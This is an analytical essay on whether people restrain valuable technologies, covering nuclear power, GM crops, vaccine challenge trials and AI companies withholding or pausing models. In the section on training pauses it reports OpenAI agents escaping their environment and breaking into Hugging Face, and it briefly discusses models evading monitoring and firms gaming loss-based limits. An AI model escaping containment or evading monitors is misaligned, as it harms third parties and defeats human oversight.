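Restraint is easier early on, when fewer people have careers or money to lose. But it is untested while nobody is able to do what has been ruled out. The agreement on mirror life looks strong now, but it will face a harder test if a laboratory comes within a year or two of creating it.

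### Whether restraint held only where little was to be gained

A sceptic could say that these scientists gave up very little, and mirror life is the best example. The National Academies heard that mirror organisms offer limited benefits compared with mirror molecules, which researchers can still make. Adamala and Glass gave up a project they had found exciting, but most of their work on synthetic cells can continue.

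A dispute over virus research suggests that scientists may be stricter about work they don't need. In June 2026, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall judged mirror organisms too dangerous under criteria they had developed for risky virus experiments. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson objects that some virus experiments would fail the same criteria, although the pair have strongly defended such research. Wain-Hobson has long opposed those experiments, so this is one side of the argument.

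AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. On those figures, scientists held back something very valuable, but the benefits would be spread across billions of people, and no company could easily charge for them. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation. Large investments arrived only when Stardust proposed to sell its technology to governments. The difficulty of charging explains the lack of companies well, but not the lack of computer studies before 2006, which scientists could have published at little cost.

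Heritable editing offers most families little medical gain, because clinics can already test embryos and choose one without the harmful gene. Some families could gain more, such as Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin and have been through repeated rounds of fertility treatment without having a child free of a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Parents might also pay a great deal for taller or cleverer children, if editing could produce them. Laws and safety problems have so far kept companies from finding out how large that market is, so this case can't settle the matter.

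Recombinant DNA research is the most direct counterexample to the objection. The scientists who paused their work did so even though they were racing to make important discoveries and some had commercial prospects. Most companies later followed rules that didn't legally bind them. But the pause was short and covered only some experiments, and everyone expected it to end. A scientist who waited seven months lost little if competitors waited too.

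None of the four cases shows scientists holding back a profitable, working technology for many years through disapproval alone. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work on AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. Investors also expect to capture much of AI's value. In this respect AI is most like recombinant DNA, where scientists' restraint lasted months and the agency that funded the research then imposed stricter limits.

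## Technologies held back by public opposition and regulation

Voters and regulators have held some technologies back for decades, much longer than the biologists' pause of 1974. Nuclear power is the largest example. The United States issued no construction permits for new reactors between 1979 and 2012, Italy closed all its plants by 1990, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. The American industry was in trouble well before Three Mile Island, the first of the three accidents that many people blame for holding nuclear power back.

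### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. People nearby received, on average, less extra radiation than they get from natural sources in two days.

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors. Koomey found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...* that about 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Companies placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

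One reason was that the power companies no longer needed the electricity. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and companies planned for that to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to about 3%. Companies normally want 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984.

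Interest rates also reached about 20% around the time of the accident. High rates hurt nuclear power badly because a plant costs a great deal to build and earns nothing until it opens. Suppose a company borrows the same amount each year during construction. Over five years at 6%, interest adds about 13% to the cost. Doubling the interest rate raises that to 27%, and doubling the construction time raises it to 32%, but doubling both raises it to 75%. A safety rule that delays construction therefore adds much more to the cost when interest rates are high, so the increase can't be neatly divided between regulation and interest rates.

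*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) attributes much more to the accident than Koomey does. Companies had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, companies finished 52 and cancelled 42. Abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than cancelling a plan, so the prospects for finishing reactors had clearly got worse. But interest rates and surplus capacity were also at their worst in those years.

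Poberejsky and Gex also estimate, by comparing the United States with a mix of countries whose earlier record was similar, that it would have about 200 more reactors today without the Three Mile Island accident. Their estimate therefore includes the effect of anything else that went wrong only in the United States after 1979. Finishing all 42 cancelled reactors would have supplied about a fifth of these. The rest would have needed new orders, which had dried up before the accident.

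Their evidence on research is weaker. Patents on obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to about 30 in 1980, but patents on reactors and power plants, which are classified separately, did not fall nearly as much. A change in research would also normally take more than a year to show up in patents.

Fear may still have held nuclear power back a lot before 1979. Local protesters stopped a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. High wages and interest rates would have made both kinds of plant more expensive, so this is some evidence that opposition raised costs.

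### Learning by doing

Builders usually get cheaper and faster with practice, which economists call learning by doing. A common formula is:

*C* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the cost of a new unit, *x* is the total amount built so far, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each time *x* doubles, the cost falls by 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. If *b* is 0.38, the learning rate is about 23%.

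Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated how construction costs changed with each doubling of the world's total nuclear capacity. The figures exclude interest:

| Country | Early reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| France | −34% | +28% |
| Germany | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% |
| South Korea | None built | −33% |

The cost of nuclear power in the United States began to rise in the late 1960s, and other countries followed. Lang estimates that nuclear power might now cost about a tenth as much if the early trends had continued. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because Lang assumes that costs would have kept falling quickly for another 45 years as builders gained experience. The first prices may also have been misleadingly low, since manufacturers sold some early American plants at a loss to win customers.

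A lack of practice can't explain why nuclear construction costs began rising, because construction starts around the world kept accelerating until 1976. American plants got more expensive even though their builders were getting plenty of practice. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) looked at the four standard designs that American companies built most. All four became more expensive as companies built more of them, and for three, the first plant was the cheapest.

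About 72% of the increase in nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a 1988 government database, the causes were many new safety rules and work that builders had to redo because designs kept changing. But MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that safety rules explain only some of the excess cost. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase to safety oversight, which probably overstates its role.

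France also shows that costs can rise without much public resistance. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government started a huge nuclear programme without a parliamentary debate, and protesters had far less success than in neighbouring countries. Nuclear power now supplies about 70% of French electricity. Yet Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that French construction costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s, partly because France moved to larger and more complex reactors. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly level since. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, locally made parts and cheap loans to state companies.

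Builders therefore seem to learn when the rules and designs stay the same for long enough. American companies probably lost skills once they stopped building. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, begun in 2013, were the first started in the United States since 1978 to be completed. Their estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020 and kept rising after that. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers on recent American plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

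### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compared growth in the number of working reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries. On average, each democracy added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year afterwards. In other countries, the fall was 0.3 at most.

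This probably exaggerates the effect of Chernobyl. Reactors take almost seven years to build on average, so construction of most of those due to open in 1987 had begun by about 1980. Construction starts had slowed after 1976, and the United States had issued no permits since 1979, so fewer reactors would have opened in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. The accident could still have had a quick effect by delaying unfinished plants, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found longer construction delays in democracies.

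Makarin and colleagues also found signs that nuclear power's competitors took advantage of the fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more money from fossil-fuel companies. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often, but did not say more about other public safety issues.

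Italy's response is easier to attribute to the Chernobyl accident. In a 1987 referendum, 70% to 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident. Being close to an accident doesn't necessarily make people more opposed to nuclear power. The Wilson Center notes that countries near Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine has gotten more than half of its electricity from nuclear power.

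In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling system at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Within about a year, Japan had suspended all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. As of February 2024, only 12 were running again. Japan's spending on nuclear research also halved between 2010 and 2015.

Shortly before the Fukushima accident, German chancellor Angela Merkel had decided to keep her country's reactors running for longer. Three days after the accident, her government cancelled the extensions, and three months later it promised to close every reactor by 2022. Falling demand or rising costs can't explain such a sudden reversal, so fear was almost certainly the main cause. The accident led Germany to close existing plants early, but the country had not started building a new one since 1982.

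AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites a study which estimated that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were worth about $0.2 billion.

American regulators licensed new reactors at Vogtle less than a year after Fukushima. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019, and Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons existing American plants have closed.

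### The nuclear revival of 2025 and 2026

AI has now created demand for that reactor's electricity. The owner plans to reopen the reactor and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, C3 News Magazine reports. Other technology companies have signed long-term contracts for nuclear power or invested in firms developing smaller reactors, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype*.

Governments have also become more enthusiastic. In May 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up reactor licensing and testing, and called for 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050, according to Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. American reactors now have a capacity of about 96 gigawatts. More than 30 countries have promised to triple the world's nuclear capacity by mid-century.

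The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large AI companies, overstates AI's role in the nuclear revival when it claims in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that the revival almost exclusively serves AI. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes the war as another reason for countries to want nuclear power. China has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022 and could overtake the United States in nuclear capacity before 2030.

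Outside Asia, the revival so far consists largely of promises. New plants are still expensive, and Weibezahn, Steigerwald and Aghahosseini (2026) point out that governments increasingly pass the financial risk to taxpayers and electricity customers. Fear could also return. In *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), two safety specialists accuse the US government of using competition in AI as an excuse to weaken nuclear safety rules. The energy researcher Jessica Lovering, who supports nuclear power, warns in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political interference could turn the public against the technology. Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon after signing the orders.

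### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make genetically modified crops by adding genes to plants, for example to help them resist insects. American farmers began planting these crops widely in 1996. The first large shipments reached Europe that year, a few months after the British government admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it made people less willing to believe officials who said food was safe.

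The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. It has since approved dozens for import, mostly as animal feed, but farmers there still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2015, the EU let individual countries ban cultivation without showing a safety risk, and most did.

Research fell too. Companies and universities proposed about three-quarters fewer field trials in 2001 than in 1998. In a European Commission survey published in 2003, about 60% of the companies that replied said they had cancelled research on genetically modified crops in the previous four years. They blamed uncertain rules and consumer hostility.

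Much of the work moved to the United States. Switzerland's Syngenta moved its crop biotechnology research there in 2004, and Germany's BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012. By 2019, farmers worldwide were growing about 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops, so European restrictions did not stop the technology.

European opposition to genetically modified crops slowed some of their development outside Europe. In 2004, Monsanto shelved a wheat modified to resist weedkiller, partly because American and Canadian farmers feared that European and Japanese buyers would refuse their harvest. Fear of a technology in importing countries can therefore slow its development in exporting countries, even when people there don't share that fear.

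Europe has begun to loosen its rules for gene-edited plants, which often contain no genes from other species. England's lighter rules took effect in November 2025. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules on modified crops. The older kind of genetic modification remains strictly controlled, nearly 30 years after the first shipments.

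### Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who gets ill. A human challenge trial needs far fewer people, because researchers deliberately expose them to the disease. Researchers have used this method for influenza, malaria, cholera and other diseases. During the covid pandemic, about 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in such trials.

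Britain ran the first covid challenge trial in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Researchers infected unvaccinated young adults to find a suitable dose of the virus and study how the disease developed, but did not test a vaccine.

AI Impacts (2023) estimates that earlier challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months sooner. The main Pfizer and Moderna trials began in July 2020 and took about four months, while a challenge trial could have taken two. If the pandemic had ended two months earlier, the United States might have avoided 90,000 to 110,000 deaths. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives an estimate of only about 20,000 avoided deaths.

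The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July. They would have needed to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which AI Impacts says usually takes at least 12 to 18 months but could take as little as eight. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, about when the ordinary trials produced their results. Companies would still have needed a large safety trial. The estimate of two months is therefore very optimistic unless researchers had prepared for a new coronavirus in advance.

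AI Impacts also describes a much riskier plan, in which volunteers would have caught covid directly from patients in spring 2020. The plan might have shown by May which vaccines worked, but manufacturers could not have produced many doses by then. The public might also have trusted the vaccines less.

In the United States, an institutional review board has to approve medical research on people, and researchers can't appeal its decisions. These boards became a legal requirement after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Boards have a reason to be cautious, because they get little credit when a trial saves lives but a lot of blame if they approve one that people later consider unethical. However, AI Impacts doesn't name any covid vaccine challenge trial that a board rejected, so it's unclear how much difference the boards made.

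### AI Impacts' conclusions

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has studied nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists genetically modified crops as a plausible case that it has not investigated.

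Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are fairly good evidence that social norms can overcome large incentives, especially when regulators can enforce them. A company that built a reactor in defiance of safety rules would lose its reputation as well as its licence. But the norms varied a lot between neighbouring countries and could change quickly, as they did in Germany.

AI Impacts also concludes that regulators can resist pressure to approve a technology because people blame them for harm but rarely for delay. This seems right. During the pandemic, for example, the US drug regulator refused to approve a vaccine before the presidential election despite political pressure. But a regulator's independence depends on politicians respecting it, and recent changes in American nuclear regulation suggest that politicians may stop respecting it when they want a technology badly enough.

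The third conclusion is that limits on using a technology slow its development. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that nuclear reactors built today still use types of design from before 1970. An experimental Chinese molten-salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran in Tennessee in the 1960s. On this view, limits in one country often push little development abroad, because a centre of innovation depends on skilled people, money and suppliers that don't easily move together. Genetically modified crops are a counterexample, since companies that already had American laboratories could easily move research there. China's falling reactor construction costs also show that another country can eventually take over.

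As with geoengineering, AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone could have captured much of the value of nuclear power. It estimates that replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year in direct costs. The switch would also prevent $30 billion in climate damage and about 20,000 deaths a year, but power companies would not earn money from those benefits. If nuclear replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, so a power company that chose gas had little financial reason to choose nuclear.

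How much drug companies gave up is also unclear. AI Impacts suggests that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more from a two-month lead, but elsewhere doubts that they could have captured that value.

Genetically modified crops are better evidence against this doubt than the cases AI Impacts studied. Europe kept them out even though seed companies were already making large profits from them in America. But European voters and governments gave up fairly little by refusing them, because Europe had plenty of food and could import modified animal feed. These cases show that public opposition can defeat companies that want to make money, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the government also expects to gain a great deal.

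### How AI differs

Nuclear power stations are easy to see and inspect, but AI Impacts observes that a data centre training a powerful AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Researchers can also work remotely, and anyone with a copy of a model can send it abroad. Still, training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and at several stages of chip production only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A government could therefore monitor the chips, at least until people learn to build equally powerful systems with far fewer of them.

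AI also pays off sooner than nuclear power. A reactor takes years to build and decades to repay its cost, which gives opponents time to organise and makes investors worry that the rules will change halfway through. An AI company can start selling a new model within months of training it, so millions of people may depend on the product by the time opponents have organised. But AI companies still need investors to fund data centres years in advance, so the threat of future limits could discourage some spending.

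Limits on use might also slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power. Builders learned to make reactors cheaply by building them for customers, but an AI company can develop and test a model without releasing it. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limiting public use would delay dangerous systems.

Restraint is harder when a technology has military value. Italy and Germany could close their nuclear power stations without weakening themselves against a rival, but a government that limits AI may fear losing an advantage in war. Treaties have had mixed success with weapons. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and nobody has tested a bomb more powerful than one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly continued to develop them.

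The kind of restraint that worked on nuclear power might also be too weak for AI. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many avoids about half the risk. If a single AI system could do serious harm to the whole world, stopping most projects would give much less protection, because one remaining project could still cause that harm.

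## AI companies that withheld or delayed systems

AI companies have held back their own systems several times without a law requiring it. Usually they delayed a release or refused certain customers while research went on as before. Two leading companies said that they had stopped or postponed training, but not until late 2026.

### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam cheaply. It first published a version with about a twelfth of the parameters, then progressively larger ones, a method called staged release.

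| 2019 | OpenAI publishes | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia describes a model with 8.3 billion; two recent graduates publish a copy of the full GPT-2 |
| October | | Google publishes T5, with up to 11 billion |
| November | The full 1.5 billion | |

The graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University, made their copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It came out eleven weeks before OpenAI's full model, so the public waited about six months for a model of that size instead of nearly nine. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy in June but decided not to publish it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

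OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented it, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to spammers. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model probably added little risk of such misuse.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did not slow research. Nvidia built a model more than five times as large during the delay, and in May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

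### Face recognition for the police

Three large companies restricted their face recognition software within four days in June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law regulated the technology. People feared mass surveillance and wrongful arrests. A US government test in 2019 had found that many systems wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

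Police could still buy face recognition from specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police. The restrictions changed who supplied the police, but there is no sign that they slowed the improvement of face recognition.

The bans have lasted much longer than the delay to GPT-2. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft has announced an end to its restrictions. But the bans have limits. In 2023, IBM won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said this system was different from the general-purpose product it had dropped. In 2024, a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition.

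### Two public appeals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticised the letter calling for a pause and said the company was working on other things. Google was developing Gemini, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 for about a year, mostly because rivals needed time to catch up, not because companies had paused.

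The same institute published a shorter statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Within five weeks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models, and Microsoft had set up a team to work on what it called "humanist superintelligence".

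### Models held back in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI delayed two products in 2025. In February, it withheld its deep research model, which searches the web and writes reports, from its API for programmers while it studied how well the model could persuade people. ChatGPT subscribers could already use the model, and it reached the API four months later. In July, OpenAI postponed its open-weight models for more safety tests and released them 25 days later. On the day OpenAI announced that delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2.

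Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for fear that attackers would use it to exploit flaws in software. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling. Selected organisations used Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic later added more organisations and estimated that, for most of the new ones, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

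Anthropic always hoped to sell models of this class. In the announcement Willison quotes, the company said it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Axios reported that when the public version, Fable 5, came out in June, selected users got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Anthropic also quietly downgraded some requests to Fable, and changed course within days after criticism.

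Constantin (2026), defending Anthropic's record in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei counts the delay as four months, from February to June. Part of that time would have gone on ordinary testing anyway. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve so large a model to everyone in April, in which case it gave up less by being cautious than it seems.

Meanwhile, rivals reached similar abilities. At the start of September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

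A delayed release can still slow competitors who learn from the released model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Among other things, they copy proven methods and train their models on American models' answers. If American companies held every model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would go about six months without new American models to learn from. The public would wait longer for new models, but the American companies' lead might not shrink.

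### Pauses in training

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their assigned environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

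OpenAI later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). This may be the same pause or a later one, and its length is unclear. Altman also said in September that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. He explained that "pacing" does not mean stopping (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

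OpenAI's competitors did not wait to release their models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had a better model by November, which it has not released.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

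Anthropic had strong models at the time. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies three unreleased models from August, September and November in charts that Anthropic published. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

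Even if Anthropic's six-week delay is real, it will probably slow the field by much less than six weeks, because rivals keep working and Anthropic's researchers can use the time and chips for other experiments. If Christiano's guess that half of a delay is later made up applied to Anthropic alone, its later models would arrive about three weeks late.

Anthropic has also stopped using new frontier models in their first 14 days for research on more capable ones, except for safety work. Researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it for two weeks, which is small unless the new model is a very large improvement.

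### Withheld findings on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately. In a joint statement, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

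The companies told the US government first. They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Anthropic was probably more open about these attacks because neither endangered any system in use.

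The companies are withholding knowledge but apparently continuing the research that produces it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the US National Security Agency had asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, which supports this argument and suggests that keeping the methods secret will delay others only for a limited time.

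### Proposals for agreed limits

Both companies now say they want rules for everyone. On 22 November, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition is that they have a replacement for today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

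Pachocki expects surprising new abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate METR calculated, a company would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, so a limit in that range could take effect soon. But Pachocki did not propose a number or a date for the first limit. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman added the broader principle that society should limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

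OpenAI used its September pause to argue for common standards, which would let a company be careful without losing ground to rivals (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). This is the situation in Grace's game, where each player does best by copying the other.

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but made three objections to basing a limit on loss.

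1. Because loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149), according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.
2. Companies could cheat. They could change the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost to themselves.
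3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pachocki had already conceded part of this. He listed four weaknesses of the measure, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories that use different data, and proposed using it with other tests. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figures.

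Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. Cheating on all these measures at once would be harder, but in his reply he doesn't give a level at which Anthropic would stop.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on loss could slow progress by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, so a year under it would bring about six months' worth of improvement. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to closed frontier models.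 The effect would also be smaller because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The essay Lifland was answering, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

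### Whether the warnings are advertising

When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Some academics accused OpenAI of seeking attention with GPT-2, and critics have made the same charge ever since. Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation leapt after its warning, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* lists the dates of Anthropic's warnings beside those of its product launches and fundraising. Anthropic went public on 19 November and announced its training delay 11 days later.

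The dates are weak evidence, because Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come near one or the other. A warning can also be both true and good for business. Willison, an independent programmer, found the security risks of Mythos credible. Other experts can check the mathematics of Anthropic's July attack on HAWK, which researchers found using Mythos Preview. The NSA called the December findings a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

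However, the fact that a system is dangerous doesn't prove that the company really held back. Better evidence would be a decision that a company interested only in publicity wouldn't make, such as giving up sales or letting a rival overtake it. It would also help if outsiders could confirm the sacrifice.

| Case | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost no revenue, since OpenAI was not selling it | The model itself, after nine months |
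| Face recognition | Little at Microsoft, which had no American police customers; some sales at Amazon | Published terms and some government contracts |
| Mythos Preview | Up to four months of general sales and part of a lead | The model's abilities, through partners and published results |
| OpenAI's September pause | An unknown amount of research time | Very little |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on one model | A disclosure to investors, but not the dates |
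| Cryptography findings | Credit for a major discovery, at least for now | Government confirmation, but not the methods |

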